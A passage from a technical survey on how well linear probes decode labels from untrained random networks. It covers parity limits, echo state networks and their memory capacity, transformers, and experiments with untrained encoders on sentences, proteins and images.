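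Mei and colleagues illustrated the rule with shifted ReLU units and inputs on a sphere in d = 50 dimensions. The label was a fourth-degree polynomial of the input's position along one direction, with 40% of its variance in each of the first two degrees and 10% in each of the next two. The error was still clearly above zero when D and N were both around d³, or 125,000. According to the rule, both would have to be well above d⁴, or 6.25 million, to remove it. Someone who knew the direction could fit the same label with five coefficients. Random features need so many units because they spread their capacity over all directions.

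### The product of all inputs

The dimension count cannot limit the parity of all d inputs, because there is only one such function and a single feature could capture it. Simon, Dickens and colleagues obtained a limit from the kernel's symmetry instead. They considered kernels that do not change when both inputs are rotated together, as is true of fully connected networks with normally distributed weights. Among parities with an odd number of inputs, a larger number never has a higher learnability, and the same holds for even numbers. For odd d, the full parity is therefore the least learnable of the 2^(d−1) odd parities, which share a total learnability of at most N. Its learnability is at most N/2^(d−1), so reaching a squared error of ε requires

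N ≥ 2^(d−1) (1 − √ε).

The derivation assumes odd d for simplicity, but the result also holds for even d because there are 2^(d−1) even parities too. With d = 20, reaching an R² of 0.9 (ε = 0.1) takes at least 358,000 examples, about a third of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. With 10,000 examples, the expected R² can't exceed 0.04.

### When the inputs are not spread out

All of these limits assume that the inputs vary freely in many directions. If only 1,000 different inputs occur, the space of all functions on them has 1,000 dimensions. So the 142,506 parities can't all be orthogonal on those inputs, and 1,000 linearly independent features can represent them all.

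Biased inputs also weaken the limits. Suppose the inputs are still independent, but each is +1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. A five-input parity is then correlated with each input, because changing any one of them usually changes the product from +1 to −1. A linear function explains 34% of the parity's variance and pairwise products explain another 38%, so the label is mostly low-degree even though its formula has five factors.

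Correlations between inputs can let a random layer capture nonlinear parts of a label even when D, N and d are of similar size. Without them, the layer would act as the noisy linear map described in the previous section. Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition*, gave the inputs a variance of 1 in every direction except one, where it was 1 + θ. The label was a nonlinear function of the input's position along another direction, and α was the cosine of the angle between these two directions.

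The key quantity in the analysis is the correlation between a random unit's weighted sum of the inputs and the input's projection onto the label's direction. The degree-j part of the unit helps predict the degree-j part of the label in proportion to the j-th power of this correlation. Without a strong direction, the correlation is about 1/√d, so terms above degree one are negligible. A strong direction aligned with the label contributes to both quantities and raises their correlation, so higher-degree terms begin to matter.

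They simulated this with d = 400, D = 500 and θ = 20, comparing the best linear activation function with the best cubic one. The errors were nearly the same for α up to 0.3, and the cubic function was clearly better above 0.6. But even with full alignment, the best linear function beat an ordinary ReLU at intermediate sample sizes, where the ReLU layer was near its error peak.

Demir and Doğan also classified photographs of airplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, with 3,072 features and 4,000 examples. They mixed the true labels with random ones to vary how strongly the labels correlated with the images. As this correlation increased, the gap between the performance of random features and that of the linear model widened. Their proofs cover only a single strong direction of limited size and activation functions that change sign with their input, but the experiments suggest the effect is more general.

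The number of directions in which the data vary strongly is therefore a better guide to what a probe can decode than the number of inputs. If most of the variation lies in ten directions, a random layer of ordinary width can represent quite complicated functions of those ten. A label that depends on directions in which the data vary little is still hard to decode.

### How training escapes the limit

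Training avoids the limit implied by the dimension count because it changes the features in response to the label. For example, a network can be trained to predict a label y that is the parity of five of its 30 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. At the first step, the weight from input j to a ReLU unit changes in proportion to the average of y·xⱼ over the examples where the unit is on. If j is one of the five relevant inputs, xⱼ cancels and y·xⱼ is the product of the other four; otherwise, y·xⱼ is a product of six inputs.

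If a random unit's bias is not zero, its on-off pattern usually correlates more strongly with a four-way product of inputs than with a six-way one, so the relevant weights tend to receive larger updates. Repeated updates can turn random units into units that respond to the sum of the five relevant inputs, and five such units are enough to compute the label.

The push is weak, however, so although the network may end up with very few useful units, finding them takes a lot of data. There are 27,405 products of four inputs, so by the dimension count with D = 1, a unit's average squared correlation with them is at most 1/27,405. An average over N examples has a sampling error of about 1/√N, so for a typical unit, it takes at least some 27,000 examples before the signal exceeds the noise. In practice it takes many more, because only a small part of the unit's on-off pattern has degree four.

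Labels that also contain simpler parts are easier to learn. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a condition that is necessary and nearly sufficient for a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent to learn a label that depends on only a few inputs, using a number of examples proportional to d. The condition is that the products in the label can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets the condition, but x₁x₂x₃ alone does not. Once the network has learned to respond to x₁, it can detect x₁x₂ more easily, and then x₁x₂x₃. Fixed features can't adapt in this way, so they still need both D and N to be at least proportional to M to capture a family of M orthogonal labels.

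Parities can be hard for other algorithms too. Hsu notes that if a learner can choose its training inputs, efficient algorithms can find any parity even when some labels are wrong. When the inputs are drawn at random and the labels are noisy, nobody knows an efficient algorithm, and researchers conjecture that none exists. A network can therefore fail to learn a parity during training even though a few of its units could represent it.

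### Choosing a label to probe

A label that is a low-degree function of the inputs, or that follows the strongest directions in the data, is a poor test of whether training created a representation, because a probe can probably already decode it from a wide random layer. A more informative label depends on a specific combination of several inputs, has little correlation with any simpler function of them, and belongs to a large family of equally plausible labels. If a probe with 4,096 features reached an R² of 0.9 on the parity of five particular tosses out of 30 fair coin tosses, random features could not plausibly explain the result, so either training or a human designer must have adapted the features to those five tosses.

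Few natural labels are this clean. Suppose a researcher probes a language model for whether a sentence contains an odd number of negations. This label is a parity over every position where a negation could occur. But if 70% of the sentences have no negation, 27% have one and 3% have two, then checking whether a sentence contains any negation is right 97% of the time. An untrained network could easily make that simpler label decodable, so a probe with 97% accuracy might have learned nothing about counting.

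The researcher can find out by scoring the probe separately on the sentences with two negations, where the two labels disagree. A better dataset would contain only sentences with one or two negations, in equal numbers, so that the presence of a negation no longer helps. Sentences with two negations may still be longer or contain different words, so the researcher should also probe an untrained copy of the network on the same balanced data.

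## Random recurrent networks and the past inputs they hold

The probes in the previous sections predicted a label from a network's response to a single input. A *recurrent network* receives a sequence one element at a time, and its activations at each step depend on the new element and on its own previous activations. A probe on these activations can therefore predict something about earlier inputs, often even when the recurrent weights are random. Engineers use this in *reservoir computing*, where they leave a random recurrent network (the reservoir) untrained and fit only a linear readout, which is a linear probe, to its activations.

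*Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) traces reservoir computing to two independent proposals. Herbert Jaeger introduced the echo state network in 2001, and Wolfgang Maass and colleagues introduced the liquid state machine, a model of the cortex built from spiking neurons, in 2002. The name "reservoir computing" dates from 2007.

### Echo states

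In its simplest form, the network that Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, described follows the rule

h(t) = f(A h(t−1) + v s(t)).

Here s(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the list of D activations, A is a D × D matrix of random recurrent weights, v holds the random input weights, and f applies a nonlinear function, usually tanh, to each entry.

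The activations also depend on the network's initial state. If this influence persisted, it would add an unpredictable part to what a probe reads. A network has the *echo state property* if the influence dies out, so that the input history alone determines the current state. Two copies that start in different states and receive the same inputs then end up in the same state.

Jaeger gave two tests for tanh networks. The first uses the largest singular value of A, which is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Since tanh's slope never exceeds 1, each step multiplies the distance between two copies' states by at most this factor. If the factor is below 1, the copies converge and the network has echo states.

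The second test uses the *spectral radius* of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. It determines how fast vectors grow or shrink in the long run when they are repeatedly multiplied by A. If the spectral radius is above 1 and the input can be zero, the network doesn't have echo states, because small disturbances of the all-zero state grow.

The spectral radius is never larger than the largest singular value, so some matrices pass neither test. In all of Jaeger's experiments, a spectral radius below 1 was enough. The usual method is therefore to draw a random matrix and rescale it so that its spectral radius is slightly below 1.

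The condition that the input can be zero matters. Without input, a single tanh unit that feeds back to itself with a weight of 2 settles at about 0.957 or −0.957, depending on where it started, so it lacks echo states. But if every input lies between 3 and 4, the argument of tanh is always at least 1, where the slope is below one half. Each step then shrinks any difference between two starting states, so the unit has echo states.

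In one demonstration, Jaeger drove a random 100-unit network with the sine wave sin(t/5) and trained the readout to produce ½ sin⁷(t/5). About 5% of the possible connections had nonzero weights, and the spectral radius was about 0.88. He discarded the first 100 steps so that the starting state no longer mattered, then fitted the readout by linear regression on the next 200. The mean squared error on new steps was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

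A seventh power is a less demanding label for random features than it looks, because the input here is very simple. The seventh power of a sine wave is a sum of sine waves at only four frequencies, and a tanh network driven by a pure sine wave produces all four. The limits are much tighter when the inputs are independent.

### Memory capacity and its bound

Jaeger proposed a measure of how much of the input history a linear readout can recover in 2002. For a delay of k steps, let

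MC_k = 1 − (smallest mean squared error in predicting s(t−k) from h(t)) / (variance of s),

where the minimum is over all linear readouts. This is the R² of the best possible linear probe for the input k steps ago. The *memory capacity* is the sum over all delays,

MC = MC₀ + MC₁ + MC₂ + …

*Memory of Recurrent Networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2024) includes the current input (k = 0), as we do here, while some other papers start at k = 1.

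If the inputs are independent and have mean zero, the memory capacity cannot exceed D. Inputs from different steps are then orthogonal labels, and by the dimension count in the previous section, the shares of orthogonal labels that D features capture add up to at most D. This limit does not depend on how the network computes its state, so it applies to nonlinear networks too.

Correlated inputs can raise the sum. Suppose each input has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, 0.81 with the one before that, and so on. A single unit that holds only the current input then captures 81% of the variance of the previous input and 66% of the one before, and its total is about 5.3. The unit has no memory, so the extra capacity comes from redundancy in the sequence. Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020), in *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks*, derived bounds for this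 case that depend on the correlations as well as on D. They also studied *forecasting capacity*, since a probe can use the same correlations to predict inputs that haven't arrived.

### Two reservoirs worked by hand

The simplest reservoir that reaches the bound is a *delay line*. With three linear units, the first copies the input, the second copies the first unit's previous value, and the third copies the second's. The state is

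h(t) = (s(t), s(t−1), s(t−2)),

so a probe recovers the three most recent inputs perfectly and nothing older. The memory capacity is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

Now connect the third unit back to the first and give all three connections the weight ρ, which is between 0 and 1. In this *cycle reservoir*, the first unit holds

h₁(t) = s(t) + ρ³ s(t−3) + ρ⁶ s(t−6) + …

The second unit holds ρ times the first unit's previous value, and the third holds ρ times the second's. Each unit therefore mixes inputs that arrived three steps apart, and the older ones act as noise when a probe reads the newest. The variance of h₁ is 1/(1 − ρ⁶) times that of the input, so a probe captures a share 1 − ρ⁶ of the variance of s(t) and ρ⁶(1 − ρ⁶) of that of s(t−3). The second unit gives the same shares for s(t−1) and s(t−4), and the third for s(t−2) and s(t−5).

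| Delay in steps | Share captured at each delay, ρ = 0.5 | Share captured at each delay, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.984 | 0.469 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.015 | 0.249 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.0002 | 0.132 |
| All delays, total | 3 | 3 |

The spectral radius of this network is ρ. Changing it spreads the memory over more or fewer delays but leaves the total at 3.

Rodan and Tiňo, in *Minimum Complexity Echo State Network*, proposed replacing random reservoirs with cycles. On a range of time-series benchmarks, cycles with a single recurrent weight value predicted about as well as standard echo state networks. They describe the memory capacity of a linear cycle as arbitrarily close to the optimum, while the calculation above gives exactly D because it includes the delay-zero term. Without that term, the total is D − 1 + ρ^(2D), which approaches D as ρ approaches 1.

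A cycle does as well as a random network, so the memory does not depend on random weights. Any recurrent connections will work if they carry earlier inputs forward in enough different directions.

### Noise

A small ρ gives cleaner recall in the table but requires larger probe weights. In a cycle of 100 units with ρ = 0.9, the probe has to multiply the last unit's activation by about 34,000 to recover the input from 99 steps ago. With ρ = 0.5, the factor is about 6 × 10²⁹, so even tiny noise in the activations would overwhelm the recovered input.

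White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, added independent noise of variance ε to every unit of a linear network at every step, with an input of variance 1. If C is the covariance matrix of the state and C_noise is the part of it that comes from noise, then

MC = D − trace(C⁻¹ C_noise).

Without noise, the second term is zero, and the capacity is D if C is invertible. Noise reduces the capacity of each direction of the state by the noise's share of the variance in that direction.

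For a long delay line whose connections have weights close to 1, the formula simplifies to MC_k = 1/(1 + ε(k+1)), because an input that has passed through k+1 units has had noise added k+1 times. With ε = 0.01, a probe captures 91% of the variance of the input from 9 steps ago and 50% for the input from 99 steps ago.

A delay line fails if a single unit drops out, so White and colleagues also studied random orthogonal networks, in which the recurrent matrix rotates the state and then shrinks it slightly. These networks kept most of their capacity when units were missing, provided the readout was fitted again, as happens when someone trains a new probe.

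How much the matrix shrinks the state matters more here than in the delay line. If it shrinks the state too much, old inputs become smaller than the noise, and if it shrinks the state too little, very old inputs accumulate and interfere with recent ones. For 400 units and ε = 0.0001, the best spectral radius was about 0.99.

Adding units does not make up for a fixed amount of noise per unit. In a large orthogonal network with the best shrinkage, a probe can recover at least half of an input's variance for about 1/(2.7ε) steps, however many units the network has. At ε = 0.01, this is about 37 steps. For that number to grow in proportion to the number of units, D, the noise variance per unit has to fall in proportion to 1/D.

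White and colleagues had less success with ordinary random matrices, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers. In their simulations, the reach of these networks did not grow in proportion to D. They thought a noise-free network of this kind could probably hold its last D inputs, but called this capacity unusable in large systems because it requires exponentially large readout weights.

### The dispute over the value for random networks

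Many later simulations of linear random networks gave memory capacities well below D. *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity* (Singh, Sankaranarayanan and Raman, 2025) still gives about 0.6D as the capacity that sparse random reservoirs achieve in practice. Other researchers proposed sparser or more regular connections to raise the capacity.

Ballarin and colleagues showed that for linear networks without noise there is nothing to raise. The state of such a network is

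h(t) = v s(t) + A v s(t−1) + A² v s(t−2) + …,

so each past input enters along its own direction, A^k v. Gonon and colleagues had given the first rigorous proof that the memory capacity equals the number of linearly independent vectors among v, Av, …, A^(D−1)v. If the entries of A and v are independent draws from continuous distributions, all D vectors are linearly independent with probability one. The reason is that their determinant is a polynomial in the weights. It isn't zero everywhere, since the delay line makes it 1, and a polynomial of this kind is zero only for an exceptional set of weights with probability zero. Almost every linear random network therefore has a memory capacity of exactly D.

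The low published values came from rounding. Multiplying repeatedly by a random matrix turns vectors towards the few directions that shrink most slowly, so each new vector A^k v lies almost entirely in the span of the earlier ones. The part outside that span shrinks faster than exponentially. Once it is below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, standard software cannot distinguish it from zero.

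Ballarin and colleagues compared the usual formula with a more stable method for networks of 100 units and a spectral radius of 0.9:

| Recurrent weights | Usual formula | Stable method |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 76 | 100 |
| Uniform | 72 | 100 |
| Sparse Gaussian | 68–69 | 100 |
| Orthogonal | 100 | 100 |

The orthogonal matrix avoids the problem because it shrinks every direction at the same rate. After 99 steps, a vector still has 0.9⁹⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵, of its original length, which is far above the rounding limit.

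Capacity estimated from a simulated sequence can instead be too high. A probe with D weights fits some of the chance variation in a sequence of T steps, which inflates the estimate at each delay by about D/T. With 100 units and 10,000 steps, that is only 0.01 per delay, but summing over 500 delays adds about 5 to the total, which can then exceed the theoretical maximum.

The correction settles the mathematical question, but the lower figures are still informative about probes. Researchers fit probes to rounded activations and usually penalise large weights, so the probes cannot use directions that contain only 10⁻¹⁶ of the signal. The memory capacity of a Gaussian random network, as Jaeger defined it, is exactly D, but its practical memory is well below D, as White and colleagues had found.

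### Nonlinear networks

In *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks* (2025), Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega showed that the memory capacity of a single fixed network with a saturating activation function can be anything from its minimum of 1 to its maximum of D, depending only on the scale of the input.

Their theorem gives the capacity when inputs are small enough or large enough. It assumes that each input is +σ or −σ with equal probability, and that the activation function is exactly linear near zero and exactly 1 or −1 for large arguments. If σ is small enough, every unit stays in the linear range, so the network is equivalent to a linear one and its capacity is D. If σ is large enough, the input outweighs the recurrent connections and drives every unit to 1 or −1. The network then has only two possible states, one for each sign of the current input, so a probe can recover the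 current input perfectly but nothing earlier, and the capacity is 1. In simulations with 30 units, the capacity of every type of network they tried fell to 1 as σ grew.

They concluded that memory capacity is not a useful measure of a network's quality. This is fair when ranking architectures, since the ranking could change with the scale of the input. But a probe is always run on a particular dataset, and capacity is well defined for that dataset. An untrained baseline for a recurrent network must therefore use the same inputs at the same scale as the trained network, because a reservoir that retains hundreds of past inputs on one dataset may retain almost none on another.

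Inubushi and Yoshimura (2017), in *Reservoir Computing Beyond Memory-Nonlinearity Trade-off*, argued more generally that nonlinearity degrades memory. They followed a small change in the state through later steps. In a nonlinear network, each step multiplies the change by the slopes of the activation function as well as by the recurrent weights. By the data processing inequality, this extra operation can't add information about the original change. But the inequality also allows for no loss, so it doesn't determine how much memory a particular nonlinearity removes.

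### Capacity for functions of past inputs

Some of the capacity that a nonlinear network loses for past inputs reappears as capacity for functions of them. Consider a unit that receives the current input and, through a neighbouring unit, the previous one, and suppose that the inputs are independent and equal to +1 or −1. By the formula for the XOR square in an earlier section,

ReLU(s(t) + s(t−1)) = ½ (1 + s(t) + s(t−1) + s(t) s(t−1)).

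Apart from the constant, the output contains the two inputs and their product in equal amounts, so a probe on this unit captures one third of the variance of each. A probe on a linear unit that computed s(t) + s(t−1) would capture half the variance of each input and none of the product's. These fractions sum to 1 for both units, but for the ReLU unit one third of the total comes from the product rather than from memory of the individual inputs.

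The *information-processing capacity* extends this accounting to all functions of past inputs. We choose a complete set of orthogonal functions of the input history, measure the share of each that a linear readout can capture, and add up the shares. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, for example, *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks* uses products of Legendre polynomials, a standard orthogonal family, applied to inputs at different delays. The shares for functions that are linear in a single past input add up to the memory capacity, and the rest measure nonlinear computation.

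The total cannot exceed D, by the same dimension count as before. It equals D if the network has echo states and its units are linearly independent. Every unit is then a function of the input history alone, so the complete set of orthogonal functions accounts for all of its variance and the total reaches the bound. With D fixed, a network can gain capacity for nonlinear functions only by giving up some memory of the inputs themselves.

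Noise breaks this equality because it takes up part of each unit's variance. Chaos also breaks it, because tiny differences in the starting state grow and the activations are not a function of the input history. Takasu and Aoyagi (2025), in *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity*, measured the capacity of random tanh networks with 1,000 units for functions up to degree nine. The total nearly equaled the number of units the readout used in a network with echo states, but fell far short of it in a chaotic network and in a noisy one.

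### Why capacity grows more slowly than the readout

Takasu and Aoyagi mainly studied how memory capacity changes as a readout uses more of a large network's units. Earlier theories treated the units as uncorrelated, which implies that doubling the number of units read doubles the capacity. In Takasu and Aoyagi's simulations, each added unit increased capacity, but by less and less.

All the units receive the same input, so their activations are slightly correlated. In a network of 10,000 units in the regime that their theory covers, a typical correlation is only around 0.01, but the effect accumulates over many pairs. Their solution is an infinite series. Let m be the share of a past input that a single unit captures on average. Where the series converges, it adds up to

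MC_k = D m / (1 + D m).

For small D this is close to D m, the value for uncorrelated units, but it never exceeds 1. If m = 0.002 at some delay, 100 units capture 17% of that input instead of 20%, and 400 units capture 44% instead of 80%. Each new unit adds less because it partly repeats what the probe has already extracted from the others.

The theory requires weak inputs and a readout of roughly √n units out of n. Takasu and Aoyagi also simulated 100 random combinations of recurrent weight scale, input strength and noise outside these limits. In networks with stronger correlations between units, the growth in capacity still slowed at a smaller D.

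As memory capacity levelled off, capacity for nonlinear functions began to rise, first for third-degree functions, then for fifth-degree ones, and so on. Even degrees were missing because tanh changes sign with its input and the networks had no constant terms. ReLU networks also gained capacity in order of degree. This resembles the degree rule for feedforward random features in the previous section, in which higher-degree parts of a label become available as D grows. The evidence for recurrent networks comes from simulations, since Takasu and Aoyagi could not derive the higher-degree capacities.

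Their result does not contradict the theorem that linear random networks have full memory. In a linear network without noise, a readout of D units has a capacity of D even if those units are only part of the network. Capacity grows more slowly when noise or nonlinearity accounts for part of each unit's variance.

### Probing an untrained recurrent state

Suppose a probe reads a recurrent state of 768 units, and the input at each step is a fair coin toss. The last 30 tosses give 30 individual values and 435 pairwise products, so the state has enough dimensions to hold all 465. A random network won't divide its capacity this neatly, but it has plenty of room for recent inputs and simple combinations of them. If a probe recovers one of these from a trained network, that is therefore only weak evidence that training created it.

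Language uses up this capacity faster because each word enters as a vector. If the vectors have 300 independent coordinates, 768 units can hold at most two complete vectors and part of a third. But researchers rarely probe for a complete vector. They may only look for a single label, such as whether the word three positions back was a plural noun, which takes up at most one dimension. Probes can therefore identify nearby words from untrained LSTMs, a gated type of recurrent network.

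Some labels that seem to require a learned rule are simple functions of the input history. The nesting depth of a string of brackets is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. If opening brackets enter as +1 and closing ones as −1, the depth is the sum of all past inputs, and a probe can decode it perfectly from a delay line longer than the string. A random network whose memory fades approximates the depth well for short strings and less well for long ones. But a random state of ordinary width can't represent a parity of the whole string, such as whether the total number of opening brackets is odd, once the string is long. Probes that look for a belief state (the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden causes of a sequence) are also worth comparing against a random network, since such beliefs often depend mainly on recent inputs.

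A researcher can make the test more demanding by varying the delay, because short delays alone can miss an effect of training. If a probe can recover the previous input from both a trained network and its untrained copy, but can recover an input from 200 steps ago, among many irrelevant ones, only from the trained network, then training has probably changed what the network retains.

Training may also leave a recurrent network's memory largely unchanged. Takasu and Aoyagi point out that in the *lazy regime*, where a network learns its task with very little change to its weights, the recurrent weights stay nearly identical to those of an untrained reservoir. Their results may therefore also describe networks trained this way.

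### What changes for transformers

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, does not carry a state from one word to the next. As Ballarin and colleagues note, it processes a whole sequence at once and uses self-attention to focus on particular entries. At each position, attention computes a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions, with weights that depend on the content. An input from 500 positions ago reaches the current position in one step instead of being multiplied by the same matrix 500 times. A transformer therefore has no spectral radius that determines how fast past inputs fade, and no starting state whose influence has to fade.

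The dimension count still limits a probe that reads a transformer's D activations at one position. But the transformer also keeps the activations at every earlier position, so its total number of activations grows with the length of the text, while a recurrent state always has D.

Random attention also makes different labels easy to decode than random recurrence does. Suppose that an untrained attention layer gives nearly equal weights to all t positions so far. Its output is then close to a plain average, in which each word contributes 1/t however long ago it came. If the inputs are independent, a probe on this average captures only a 1/t share of any particular word's contribution, but it can read the total almost perfectly. A probe that knows t can therefore easily decode counts, such as the number of negations so far or the nesting depth of brackets. The average loses word order unless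 the transformer adds position information to the vectors before averaging them, as most do. Attention heads with less even random weights would supply other averages, and the nonlinear layers that follow would combine them into random features of the text. An untrained recurrent network is therefore a poor baseline for a transformer, which should instead be compared with an untrained transformer that has the same position information and text lengths.

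## How untrained encoders score on language, proteins, images and EEG

If an untrained network supplies a probe with random features, adding units should improve the probe's scores, but only if a nonlinearity makes those units new functions of the input. The probe should need more labelled examples than it would on a well-trained network. It should recover facts about the input itself easily but do poorly on labels that depend on particular combinations of inputs. Experiments on sentences, proteins, images and brain recordings bear on these predictions, although most of the researchers had other aims. The language studies date from 2018 and 2019, when LSTMs were the usual *encoders* (networks that turn a sentence into one or more vectors), so their trained networks are long out of date. The brain-recording studies are from late 2026.

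### Adding random units

In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) built sentence vectors with random, untrained encoders. The inputs to these encoders were trained GloVe word vectors, which represent each word with 300 numbers. The simplest encoder multiplied each word vector by a random 4,096 × 300 matrix, then took either the mean or the maximum of each entry over the sentence. They also tried a random LSTM and an echo state network. They then trained a logistic-regression classifier on the sentence vectors for ten tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a film review or the type of a question.

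Averaged over the ten tasks, pooling the 300-dimensional word vectors directly scored 79.9, the random projection 81.8 and the echo state network 82.7. InferSent, an LSTM trained on a large set of hand-labelled sentence pairs, beat the best random encoder by only 1.7 points on average. SkipThought, which took about a month to train, scored 0.4 points below it. Both comparisons slightly favour the random encoders, because they use the best of the three random encoders on each task. Compared with the echo state network alone, InferSent was 1.8 points ahead and SkipThought 0.3 points behind. SkipThought also used older word vectors, so its lower score is weak evidence about whether training an encoder helps.

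Wieting and Kiela explained the benefit of more dimensions by Cover's theorem. With mean pooling, this can't be right. The mean of the projected word vectors e₁, …, eₙ is the projection of their mean,

(1/n) Σ W eᵢ = W × (1/n) Σ eᵢ,

so the whole step is linear and the 4,096 features still span at most 300 dimensions. Taking the maximum is nonlinear and can add new functions, as can the ReLU that they sometimes applied after pooling. They let validation data choose between mean and maximum for each task, so their scores mix the two cases.

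In another experiment, which comes close to a control, they linearly projected finished InferSent vectors from 4,096 to 24,576 dimensions. No score rose by more than 0.5 points on the six tasks that classify single sentences. Over the same range, the echo state network's score on question types rose from 87.9% to 92.2%, since its extra units can compute new functions of the words.

The gain from projecting word vectors to 4,096 dimensions also varied by task. It was 7 points on classifying questions by type, 4 to 5 points on two tasks that compare a pair of sentences, and less than 2 points on each of the other seven. For sentence pairs, the standard evaluation software gives the classifier the products and absolute differences of the two vectors' entries. These are nonlinear, so on those tasks even a linear projection gives the classifier new functions of the word vectors.

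Training the word vectors mattered more than training the encoder. When Wieting and Kiela replaced GloVe with random word vectors, the best scores fell by an average of 5.4 points, about three times InferSent's lead over the random encoders. With random word vectors and their usual way of drawing weights, pooled vectors of 300 numbers per word averaged 69.6, and projecting them to 4,096 dimensions raised the average to 75.7. Pooled vectors of 4,096 independent numbers per word did best, averaging 76.7. Longer independent vectors increase the number of dimensions the features span, so Cover's count is relevant here even with mean pooling.

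*Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (Amid, Anil and colleagues, 2022) provides a cleaner test of width on images, because each feature is the single output of a separate untrained network, so adding features adds independent random functions. On the photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a linear classifier did about as well on a random linear projection of the pixels as on the pixels themselves, and widening the projection didn't help. With the nonlinear random features, accuracy rose steadily as features were added, for every architecture tested.

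They also ran the experiment on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand categories. A linear classifier got 3.4% of test images right from about 150,000 pixel values and 10.3% from 4,096 random features, drawn from untrained copies of the image classifier ResNet-18. With 31,568 features, nearly eight times as many, it reached 12.2%. Both results fit the theory, because relatively few random features can capture the simpler parts of a label, while the rest requires rapidly growing numbers of them. These accuracies are still far below those of Alain and Bengio's probes deep in a trained ResNet-50, which were right about 69% of the time.

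Lu, Lu and Moses (2021) also cited Cover's theorem in *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression Can Predict Protein Function*. They varied the width of a random network with two sigmoid layers from 2 to 2,048 and fitted a linear regression on its output. On rhodopsins, a family of light-sensitive proteins, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values rose from −0.11 at 32 dimensions to 0.48 at 512. Their description suggests that the network processes each amino acid separately and then averages over the protein. If so, its features depend only on how often each of 21 symbols occurs and would span at most 21 dimensions at any width. A fixed penalty on the regression weights could still produce the rise, because a wider network can represent the same function with smaller weights.

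### Reducing the number of labels

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed LSTMs for two kinds of grammatical tag. Part-of-speech tags sort words into 45 types, such as plural noun. The 1,327 supertags also describe how a word combines with the words around it. The untrained LSTMs had random word vectors and random recurrent weights. Each probe had a trained hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, so it was more powerful than a linear probe. They trained the probes on 1% (a few hundred), 10% or all of the labelled sentences, and compared them with a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

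| Tags and share of labels used | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

When the probe is trained on all the labels, the untrained network trails the best trained one, a bidirectional language model, by about 3 points on parts of speech and 8 on supertags. With 1% of the labels, it trails by more than 20 points on both and does worse than the simple rule. The prediction about labels clearly held. Random vectors for two nouns are no more alike than those for a noun and a verb, so the probe has to learn each word's tag separately. A trained network places similar words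 close together, so the probe can learn to recognise many nouns from a few labelled ones.

The layers of the untrained network show the same effect. Mixing in neighbouring words through the first LSTM layer raised part-of-speech accuracy from about 90% to 94% when the probe was trained on all the labels, but lowered it from about 79% to 74.5% with 1% of them. According to the learning-curve formula, this can happen because the information about neighbours acts as noise until the probe has enough examples to use it.

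A shortage of labels can reverse the comparison between trained and untrained networks. Zhang and Bowman also trained LSTMs as autoencoders, which have to reproduce their input sentence. The first layer of every autoencoder scored below the untrained network on both kinds of tag when the probe was trained on all the labels, but above it when the probe was trained on 1% of them. A researcher who ran only the experiment with all the labels might conclude that autoencoder training had taught the network nothing useful about grammar.

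### Recovering the input

Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on the untrained network did well by identifying the neighbouring words and memorising which tags went with them. To test this, they trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of steps before or after the current one, from a list of about 1,000 words. Probes on untrained LSTMs did better than those on any trained LSTM. A random recurrent state can hold several recent words, and training hasn't made it discard them. The trained networks' advantage in predicting tags therefore can't come from better access to the words themselves.

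*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau et al., 2018) found something similar for whole sentences. Its untrained encoders had random weights but received trained word vectors. One task was to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. A logistic-regression probe was right 88.8% of the time on an untrained LSTM that took the maximum of each unit over the sentence. Its accuracy was only 58.3% when the same architecture had been trained to translate into French, and 17.5% when it had been trained as an autoencoder. The autoencoder must have kept much of the information about the words, since it had to reproduce the sentence. Conneau and colleagues suggest that it stored this information in a form their probes couldn't easily read.

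Accuracy depends heavily on how an untrained encoder summarises the sentence. When the vector was the LSTM's last state instead of the maximum over all states, accuracy on the same task was only 43.8%, as expected if the last state retains less information about earlier words. An untrained eight-layer convolutional encoder reached 17.1%, even though averaging its input word vectors gives 91.6%.

Untrained networks also reproduce some patterns across layers that look like products of training. Earlier work had found that the first layer of translation LSTMs was better than the second for predicting part-of-speech tags, and Zhang and Bowman found the same order in untrained LSTMs. The first layer was also better for identifying the words next to the current one, while the second tended to be better for more distant words. Stacking layers lets information from farther away reach the upper layer,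 even without training.

### Simple labels and labels that need word order

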